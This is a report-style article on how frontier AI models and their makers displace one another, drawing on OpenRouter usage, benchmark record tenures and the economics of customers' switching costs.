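# Entrenchment and displacement among frontier AI models

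## What it means for one AI model to displace another

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Most come from a fairly small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Each company releases models under a family name, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Kimi, and often adds several new versions a year. A new version usually scores higher on tests than the one before it, costs less, or both. Customers sometimes abandon the older version within weeks and sometimes keep using it long after something better has come out.

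How quickly customers switch models also matters outside the industry. If they switch quickly, developers have a reason to hurry their releases, and older versions that people trust may not stay available for long. If they rarely switch, one company's early lead could become lasting dominance.

### How people reach a model

Most people use frontier models through a chat application such as ChatGPT, either free or for a monthly subscription. Software companies more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. They pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Customers pay one rate for the tokens in the request and a higher rate, typically about three times as much, for the tokens in the answer, with a steep discount for text that the system has already stored from an earlier request (Demirer,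 Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). With some models, customers also pay for the intermediate reasoning the model generates before answering.

The remaining route is to download the model. Some makers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone with the hardware can run such an open-weight model and often fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. Other companies can also host it and sell access, and Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some models. Customers of a closed model depend on its maker or on the few cloud companies the maker has licensed.

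How users access a model affects who decides when to replace it. A chat company can move its subscribers to a new version by changing the default. An API customer has to change a setting and ought to test the result first. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker does later.

### Versions, makers and base models

In this report, displacement means that use shifts from an incumbent to a successor. The incumbent can be a model version, a company, or the model that others build on.

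The clearest case of one version displacing another came in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from software developers to hundreds of models. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about the same number of tokens, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The new version replaced the old one without reducing Anthropic's total usage.

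A displaced version can keep some of its usage. Demand for Claude 3.7 stayed substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of requests to hosted open-weight models, found old and new versions in use side by side. The paper suggests that an old version remains a safe baseline for customers who have tested it and tuned their prompts and cost controls to it. That is plausible, but the study covered a single period and did not follow customers over time, so it cannot show how many were staying with the old version and how many were still switching.

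A maker is displaced when its customers switch to a rival. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). But a maker can also keep its lead while its top models lose share. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that two DeepSeek models once accounted for more than half of all open-weight use on the platform. Within about a year, no single open model had more than a quarter, but DeepSeek was still the largest open-weight maker by volume.

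Base models follow yet another course. Developers take an open-weight model, fine-tune it for a purpose and publish the result, which counts as a derivative of the original. The base loses its place when they start new derivatives from something else. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and compared them with OpenRouter traffic. Meta's Llama had fallen to zero in their traffic figures by January 2026, while about a tenth of new derivatives still started from it. (The zero needs a footnote of sorts: OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most-used open models each month, so Llama had dropped out of the top ten, and some people were surely still running it.)

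In the same comparison, Alibaba's Qwen family leads in downloads and derivatives, while DeepSeek leads in tokens. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models, which are easy to download and adapt, whereas DeepSeek's strength is in large models that most people would rather rent than run themselves. A company could therefore lose to a rival on one measure without having competed on the other.

### Taking use away and adding to it

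A new model can succeed without taking use from existing models. Suppose a maker releases a model that soon handles 10 billion tokens a day. Of these, 6 billion come from the maker's previous version, which had been handling 8 billion a day, and 1 billion come from rivals, which together had been handling 12 billion. The other 3 billion are new use, meaning work that nobody had given to an AI model before.

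| Invented example, billions of tokens a day | Before the release | After |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's previous version | 8 | 2 |
| The maker's new version | 0 | 10 |
| All rivals | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | 23 |

The previous version has lost three quarters of its use, so by any standard it has been displaced. The rivals have lost one twelfth of theirs, but their market share has dropped from 60% to 48%, mostly because total use grew. If the 1 billion tokens they lost had been new use instead, the rivals would have kept all 12 billion tokens and their share would still have fallen to 50%.

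Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, while their own volume grew nearly fortyfold. These models lost share but not total use, although individual customers did leave during those months. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. Helped by subsidised prices and free access in a popular coding application, it took a large share within a week, but Demirer and colleagues saw no break in the trends of the other leading models.

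Economists use the diversion ratio to measure how demand shifts between products when one of them appears, disappears or changes price. In the invented example, 60% of the new model's use came from its predecessor, 10% came from rivals and 30% was new demand. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provided some of the first evidence of this kind for language models.

The evidence for displacement is indirect. OpenRouter publishes usage totals for each model but not each customer's movements, so Fradkin, and later Demirer and colleagues, compared usage before and after a release and inferred how customers had moved between models. This works only if nothing else disturbed the market at the same time, such as a large application joining the platform. The later study also covered at most about 20 days on each side of a launch, so it doesn't capture customers who took three months to switch.

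Growth can also hide displacement. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, use of DeepSeek's V3 and Claude 3.7 flattened but did not fall. If their use would otherwise have grown, they lost business, though usage data cannot prove what would have happened without the release. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), a report by the consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that Claude gains users after OpenAI releases a model and ChatGPT gains them after Anthropic does, and concludes that the contest is not zero-sum. That may well be right, but the finding should be treated with caution because both companies would gain users in most months anyway in a market growing this fast.

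### Share of what?

Whether one model or maker has overtaken another depends on the measure, which is usually tokens, money, paying customers or users.

A maker's **token share** is its portion of all the text that a marketplace or cloud service processes. It is the most detailed public measure, but OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending. Models differ in how much they write. Taboga notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens of output on one standard set of tests, compared with 63 million for the median model, so a customer who switched to it could double their token count without getting any more work done. Prices differ far more. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese maker Z.ai, so the same money bought about eleven times as many tokens from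 GLM-5.2.

Measuring displacement by spending accounts for price, but a few very large buyers dominate the result. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which tracks payments by US businesses that use the finance platform Ramp, reports that 1% of these businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. A maker's share of spending could therefore collapse if it lost a few of its largest customers, but change little if it lost hundreds of small ones. Spending can also lag behind use for long periods because prices keep falling.

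**Paying customers.** This measure counts each business once, whatever its size. In Ramp's data, any payment during the month qualifies a business. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that this leaves out free tools and includes subscriptions that nobody opens. A business can also pay several makers at once, which economists call multihoming, so one maker can gain customers without another losing any. In October 2026, the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85%, although only 57% of the businesses paid for any AI.

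User counts are the figures companies are most eager to publish, though they define them the least consistently. Google announced a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August 2026. OpenAI had by then reported a billion weekly users of ChatGPT, which is much harder to reach, since someone who opens an app just once in a month counts as a monthly user. Outside firms estimate website visits instead, but 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, explains that these estimates leave out phone apps, where much of Gemini's use happens. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) estimates that ChatGPT's web traffic grew only about 1.5 times in a year when its weekly users roughly tripled.

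There were several leaders in October 2026 because each measure covered different people. DeepSeek came first on OpenRouter, where developers shop for cheap tokens. Among the American firms that use Ramp, Anthropic had the most paying customers. ChatGPT led with the general public, drawing more than half of all visits to AI chat websites.

### Lasting incumbency or repeated replacement

According to the hypothesis of lasting incumbency, whoever is established tends to stay established. Taboga makes the economic case for it, arguing that customers buy a working service rather than a set of weights. The service includes software tools, reliable capacity, legal guarantees and a history of past conversations, none of which a rival acquires by training an equally good model. According to the opposing hypothesis of repeated replacement, these advantages don't hold for long against a better or cheaper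 product. The best evidence for it comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February.

The two views predict different things at each level.

| What may be displaced | If incumbency lasts | If replacement repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A version | Customers stay with a version they have tested, even after a better one appears | Most use moves to newer versions within weeks or months |
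| A maker | Customers whose maker falls behind wait for its next version | Customers cross to whichever maker has the best or cheapest model |
| A base model | Developers keep building on the base that their tools and earlier work fit | Developers start new projects from the strongest open weights available |

The answer can differ from row to row. Versions can turn over quickly while the makers keep their positions, as appeared to happen in the Claude 3.7 episode. But a maker's position can mean its rank or its membership in the leading group. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025, so first place changed hands repeatedly, but the number of makers with closed models on the platform stayed at ten from April to December. This is replacement if judged by first place, but incumbency if judged by membership in the group.

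Entrenchment means keeping usage after something better or cheaper for the same work is available. A maker that stays ahead because its next version is again the best has not shown entrenchment, so the useful evidence comes from periods when the incumbent is behind. Fradkin found what looked like such a period in spring 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept more use than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite costing more than twice as much and scoring lower on a coding test (60% against 73%). But for part of that time, Gemini 2.5 Pro was available only as a free trial with usage limits, which may have held down its use. Programmers may also have preferred Claude for qualities the test did not measure, in which case their continued use was not entrenchment.

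## How long a leading model stays ahead on benchmarks

Judging whether an incumbent is entrenched requires knowing when a better model was available. The usual evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which testers score every model. No single benchmark covers everything a general-purpose model does, so testing organisations combine several into a composite index and rank models by the total.

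### How a composite index works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, publishes the widely quoted Intelligence Index. The November 2026 version averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one of the coding tests, a model has to change real open-source software well enough that the project's maintainer would accept the result. In one of the general knowledge tests, it answers 3,000 factual questions and loses marks for guessing wrongly instead of declining to answer. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, which average to about 26.

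Most of the tests yield a percentage, but the knowledge-work test with the largest weight yields an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating is based largely on AI judges' comparisons of two models' work on the same business problem. Artificial Analysis converts it to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's leading score of 1,812 becomes 66%. The 500 and 2,000 are conventions, and dividing by 3,000 instead would make a lead on this test count for a third less, which could change which model ranks first when scores are close.

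An index point therefore has no fixed value to a customer. Under the current weights, a model gains one point by solving 4 more of 40 research-level physics problems, by correctly answering 100 more of 1,000 exam questions, or by guessing 20 percentage points less often on questions it can't answer. A hospital might value the reduction in guessing far more than the physics improvement.

Gains and losses on a benchmark can also cancel out. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but when it lacked the right answer it guessed 72.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the older version. Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same score on that test, but users worried about confident mistakes had a reason to stay with Claude Fable 5.

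### The record since 2023

The Intelligence Index is poorly suited to comparing models across several years because its tests keep changing. Epoch AI, a research institute, built its *Epoch Capabilities Index* for long comparisons. It puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI lists record-setters separately for models that reason step by step before answering and models that don't. Merging the two lists as of 1 September 2026 gives 18 successive leaders.

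| Model | Maker | Took the record | Score | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
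| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
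| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 84 by 1 September |

GPT-4 held the record for almost a year. Since the start of 2024, 16 models have taken the record and then lost it. They held it for a median of 48 days, and none held it for more than 104 days.

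A median for the years before 2024 would be based on GPT-4 alone. Demirer and colleagues also count GPT-3.5 Turbo as a leader and estimate that each model led for roughly a year. They also find that frequent changes of leader began in 2024. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo figure probably reflects use rather than capability, since the model's June 2023 version scores 13 points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scale.

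Leading models stopped holding the record for a year at a time before progress sped up, so faster progress doesn't seem to be the cause. The leaders of early 2024 were losing the record within five to twelve weeks, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. The more obvious change is that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, and Google soon would.

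Many of these records were set by small margins, though. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, while Epoch AI's 90% ranges for each of these models span about six points or more. Requiring a successor to win by at least two points, an arbitrary threshold equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, doubles the median tenure since 2024 to about 100 days. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, still led on 1 September.

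Leads last longer when counted by company instead of by model version, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. Only three companies appear in the table. OpenAI held first place for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, including three unbroken spells of about six or seven months. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

### First place in 2026

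Artificial Analysis' rankings extend the record into November and give a different impression of who was ahead. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported the leaders of January and February, and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the ranking for 7 June. The later rows come from Artificial Analysis' own announcements.

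| Date in 2026 | In first place | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 4.0 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 4.0 |
| 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 4.0 |
| Mid-June | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 4.1 |
| 6 August | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 4.1.1 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 5.0 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5.0 |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 61 or more | 5.0.1 |

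The June scores imply a ninth leader, GPT-5.5, for the five weeks between its release on 23 April and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. There may have been others between the dates listed. Nine leaders in under eleven months is at least as fast a turnover as Epoch AI's figures show, but five of the nine came from Anthropic and only two from OpenAI. In late February, Google led this index while OpenAI held Epoch AI's record, so which company leads depends partly on who chooses the tests.

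How long a model leads also depends on whether a rival counts before the public can use it. Artificial Analysis generally ranks the models it can test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the model first while Google was offering it only to selected users. Claude Opus 5.5 had taken first place on 22 September, so by this rule it led for 36 days. If only publicly available models count, Opus 5.5 led until Claude Fable 5.2 appeared, possibly as late as 18 November, which would make its lead 57 days.

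In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first by four points but noted that it was unavailable at the time, which left Claude Opus 4.8 as the highest-ranked available model.

By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Gemini 4 Neon third. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI had moved faster in September, when it replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days.

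### How far behind open-weight models are

One way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score at release and find when a closed model first reached it. On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek-R1 was about a month behind in January 2025, Kimi K2.5 was nearly six months behind in January 2026, and Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind in July 2026. These estimates are rough. The 90% range for Kimi K3's score allows a lag of anywhere from under three months to just over seven.

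An open model also compares best with closed models on the day it is released. On 1 September, Kimi K3 still had the highest score of any open-weight model, but closed models had passed that score in early March, so the lag had reached about six months.

The gap in points depends heavily on the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0 of its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which was 26 points behind the best closed model and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

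Part of the jump from 3 to 12 comes from what the new tests measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one test of command-line work (67%), but it scored 34% on a similar test built from scientific research, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight makers may have tuned their models to well-known public tests, or their models may be weaker at science. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to customers. If the models are weaker mainly at science, a company that wants routine coding done may face hardly any lag.

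### What the rankings can hide

Once the best models all score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer shows which is better, and its owner has to replace it or make it harder. The January 2026 version of the Intelligence Index dropped three older tests, and top scores fell from 73 to 50. For its current physics test, Artificial Analysis leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts.

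Each new version of the index shifts the scores of models that haven't changed. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 61 to 56 within about ten days in June when version 4.1 was introduced. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on 30 September. Four weeks later, on version 5.0, Astra was seven points ahead. The index went through nine versions between January and November, so a chart joining the published scores would not reliably show how long a model led.

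Makers can also train models on leaked test questions, or on large numbers of tasks that resemble the public ones, which raises a model's score faster than its usefulness. Artificial Analysis has responded by basing 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. This helps with leaks but can't determine which skills are worth testing. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) considers that choice harder than raising the scores.

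Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated model capability with and without the benchmarks suspected of contamination by leaked questions. The ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models changed enough to shift Zhu's estimate of the rate of decline in quality-adjusted prices by two thirds. Tenure calculations depend on the order of models, so the stable ranking is fairly reassuring for them. It is less reassuring about first place in particular, because a correlation across all the models can stay near 1 even if the top two swap places.

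Public rankings leave out models that their makers do not release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic did not release it to the public. A change of leader therefore reflects a decision to release a model as well as an advance in capability. Before Gemini 4 Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a closed model above its cheaper Flash class, and its low ranking in that period may be a poor measure of what it had in the laboratory. A released model's score may also include another model's work. Safety filters passed about 8% of the index's tasks from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the score that put Fable in first place was for the two models combined.

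Many leads are too small for a customer to notice. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 61 in July, when the model narrowly passed Claude Fable 5, and at 63 after updating its graders and one of its tests in August. That two-point change was larger than the one-point lead that put Gemini 4 Carbon in first place in October.

Cost differences are much easier to notice. On version 5.0, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 scored 58 only at its maximum effort setting. At its lowest, which cost a tenth as much, it scored 35, so a customer who lowered the setting to save money could lose 23 points without changing models.

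## What it costs a customer to change models

Even when a new model comes within a few points of the current one at an eighth of the cost per task, a customer that changes to it may have to adjust its instructions, repeat its tests and get a new supplier approved. Economists call these expenses switching costs. They arise whenever a customer has invested in its current seller and would have to make the same investment again for a new one (Klemperer 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). A customer moves when the gain over the relevant period exceeds the cost of moving.

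### Low prices first, high prices later

The simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) has two identical sellers, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a seller c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer s. In the second period, the seller that already has the customer can charge almost c₂ + s, because switching to a rival that charges c₂ would cost the customer c₂ + s in total. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first-period price down to c₁ − s.

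If service costs $100 in each period and switching costs $30, the customer pays $70 in the first period and $130 in the second. The total is $200, the same as it would be without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer think that in real markets switching costs more often raise prices overall, partly because sellers concentrate on the customers they have and stop competing hard for each other's.

AI companies make low opening offers, such as the free access that helped launch Grok Code Fast 1. But they mostly publish one price per token for all customers, so they can't easily charge captive customers more. For such sellers, Farrell and Klemperer predict a "fat-cat" effect, in which a company with many captive customers keeps its price high to profit from them, leaving room for a cheaper entrant to win the new ones. The incumbent's share then tends to shrink even though few of its customers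 leave. In a market growing this fast, switching costs may therefore protect a company's existing business much better than they protect its market share.

Economists have mostly studied the costs of switching between companies. Farrell and Klemperer mention in a footnote that IBM's customers once faced costs in switching between its own computers, until the compatible System/360 family arrived. AI customers face the same kind of cost whenever a developer replaces a version of the model they use.

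### When it pays to skip a model

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a model, and a successor can do the same work for 30% less. Switching would cost $150,000 and save $25,000 a month, so the firm would recover the cost in six months. If no newer model is due for a year, the firm would save $300,000 in that time, $150,000 more than the switch cost, so it should switch.

Now suppose another model is due in four months and the firm expects to adopt that one too. Moving now would gain the firm only $100,000 before then, less than the migration costs, so it would do better to skip a generation. The table compares its options over twelve months, assuming that the later model does the work for half the original price.

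| Plan | Saving before migration costs | Net gain if each migration costs $150,000 | Net gain if each costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Move now and stay there | $300,000 | $150,000 | $285,000 |
| Skip this model and move in four months | $333,000 | $183,000 | $318,000 |
| Move now and again in four months | $433,000 | $133,000 | $403,000 |

Moving twice is the worst of the three ways to move when a migration costs $150,000 and the best when it costs $15,000. The threshold is $100,000, the amount the first successor saves the firm before the next one arrives. More frequent releases lower this threshold, which can give customers a reason to skip some models.

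Customers that spend more on models recover the cost of switching sooner. With the same 30% discount and the same $150,000 switching cost, a firm spending $100,000 a year would need five years to break even, while one spending $10 million would need 18 days. Large firms have more systems to convert, but the work of rewriting and testing a system doesn't grow in proportion to its traffic, so the biggest spenders should respond fastest to a cheaper model.

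The example also assumes the firm already knows that the successor does the work equally well. In practice the firm has to find this out, which can be most of the expense of switching.

### What ties a customer down

An application sends a model standing instructions, called a prompt, with each request. Developers adjust prompts to suit how one model responds, so prompts tie a customer mainly to one version of a model. Even a customer that stays with OpenAI has to deal with this when it changes versions. In its guide to GPT-4.1, which *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes, OpenAI warned that prompts written for other models might not work immediately because the new model followed instructions more closely.

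The changes to the code are often tiny. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for projects that had moved off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The median project that only sent prompts added 6 lines. Projects whose models used tools added 63, those that searched documents added 155, and those with fine-tuned models added nearly 700. Only 8% of the changes touched a prompt, and under 5% mentioned a set of evaluation tests. Many of these developers seem to have replaced the model's name without adjusting their prompts or testing the new model.

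*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million queries a month. Verint began with eleven candidate models and dropped two that could not reliably produce the required format. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far they could trust an automatic grader, which then compared the remaining nine models with Haiku. The old prompt, written for Claude, worked surprisingly well on other models, and neither manual rewriting nor automatic tools clearly improved it. Testing was the larger burden, and Verint faces it about once a year for each of more than a dozen products. Once it had to test anyway, it chose models from Alibaba and Amazon over Anthropic's newer ones.

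Some customers find the prompts harder to move. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a technology leader whose company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI and expected changing models to take a lot of engineering time. SaaStr, a site for software companies, repeats the quote.

Customers have more to redo when they change models if they use agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor or a customer database. Someone has to connect each tool, describe it in the format the new model expects and decide what the agent may do with it. Taboga points to coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which companies build into the systems that test and release their software. Most of this work ties the customer to a maker rather than to a particular version of its model, since Anthropic's next version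 will run in the same Claude Code set-up.

Changing models in the middle of a job also costs extra, because the new model has none of the earlier text stored and the customer loses the discount for stored text. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that had a long history stored with a Qwen model that did not. The request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as much for 200,000, although Qwen was more than 40% cheaper when neither model had anything stored. Customers can avoid the extra cost by finishing a job before they switch, so it ties them to a version only briefly.

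Chat memory ties individuals to a maker. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for personal hobbies because teaching another model the same preferences would take too much effort. A new version of Gemini can draw on the old conversations, whereas a rival starts without them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat users, found that 82% of 170 active users had two or more models and took this as a sign of low switching costs. It is better evidence that adding a second model is easy, since someone with years of history in ChatGPT can try Claude for an essay without giving anything up.

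Data and security approval can apply to an individual model or to its supplier. Verint vets individual models for privacy, bias, licensing, cost and availability in its customers' regions, which ruled out many candidates before any testing. A new version may need the same checks. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies also want audits, documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. Those arrangements can carry over to a maker's next version. If the supplier is a cloud company that offers models from several makers, they may also carry over to a rival's model.

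Large companies seem to be relying less on that arrangement. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives at 100 of them for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the AI companies, up from about 40% in March 2024.

Contracts can create a switching cost even when changing models would not cause any work to be lost. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of frequent-flyer programmes, which give travellers a financial reason to stay with an airline. A customer that has promised to spend a certain amount with an AI company in return for a discount has a similar reason to stay. If the discount covers all of the company's models, it encourages the customer to stay with the company but not with any particular model, and only until the contract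 ends.

**Staff habit** is harder to measure. Staff can become attached to a version because they like how it answers, or to a maker because they know its application well. In the 2026 survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, but only 46% of OpenAI's had GPT-5.2 or its Pro version. Some of OpenAI's customers kept older models because they worked well enough, which could reflect habit or a sound judgement that their tasks were easy. Customers had also had less time to adopt GPT-5.2, which had been out for only about seven weeks when the survey appeared, compared with four months for Sonnet 4.5.

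### What makes moving cheaper

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes common standards and converters as two ways to make incompatible products work together, and AI has both. The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting models to tools, so a company doesn't have to rebuild every connection for each model maker. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the protocol lowers switching costs but leaves some of the work, because applications still handle logins and the choice of model in their own ways.

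A customer of a routing service such as OpenRouter writes its software for one interface, and the service translates each request and forwards it to the chosen model. The service can also pick the cheapest or fastest host and switch to another model when the first is unavailable. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter charges 5.5% on the credits its customers buy. A customer that buys $1 million of credits a year therefore pays $55,000 in fees, more than a third of the cost of one migration in the example. The fee makes sense for a firm that changes models often, but it doesn't cover testing whether the new model is good enough.

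Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's sample took place in code that already used a router or something similar. These migrations added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 in projects without one. This suggests that routers save only a modest amount of code, though the projects with routers may simply have been larger, which could explain the difference.

Data export helps customers move memory and stored documents if the new service can use the exported data. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* warns that memory services and hosted vector stores (databases that let a model search a company's documents by meaning) make leaving more expensive. A firm can avoid much of this expense by keeping its original documents and conversation records in its own systems from the start.

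Models can also do some of the migration. In Kim's sample, 43% of the changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. *What a diff makes* (2025), which studied ordinary software updates, reports model charges of $0.41 and $3.79 for two ways of updating the same project. At those prices, editing the code is almost free apart from the time someone spends checking it. But if testing accounts for $120,000 of the $150,000 in the example, free editing would still leave the cost above the $100,000 threshold, and the firm would still skip a generation.

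### What the premium for closed models measures

Customers have paid far more for closed models than for open ones with similar scores, and Taboga takes this as a sign of switching costs. Taboga cites an MIT Sloan summary for the estimate that moving work to open models would save about $25 billion a year. Nagle and Yue (2025) calculated that figure in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*.

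Nagle and Yue used prices and token counts from OpenRouter for 14 weeks in the summer of 2025. For each week, they identified the closed models that some open model beat on both price and a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. They calculated that if customers had moved all the work of each beaten model to a better open one, total spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how the replacement was chosen. Applying the median, 70.6%, to an estimated market of $35.1 billion for 2025 gives a saving of $24.8 billion.

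Most of that figure is extrapolation, since OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. It ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other estimates of the market's size and the possible saving. The calculation also leaves out the cost of migrating. On OpenRouter, the median saving is $128 million a year, or about $32 for each of the platform's four million developers. A few large customers surely account for most of it. For a typical developer, an afternoon of testing would cost more than a year's saving, so even a very small switching cost could keep those developers from changing models.

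For the larger customers, Nagle and Yue list several possible explanations: switching costs, brand loyalty, security worries, legal protection, ignorance of the alternatives, and qualities that benchmarks don't measure. They say they cannot separate these, but other evidence can narrow the list a little.

Usage on OpenRouter suggests that switching costs are not the main reason customers pay more for closed models. OpenRouter is designed to make changing models easy, yet closed models still handled about 80% of its customers' tokens at roughly six times the price of open models.

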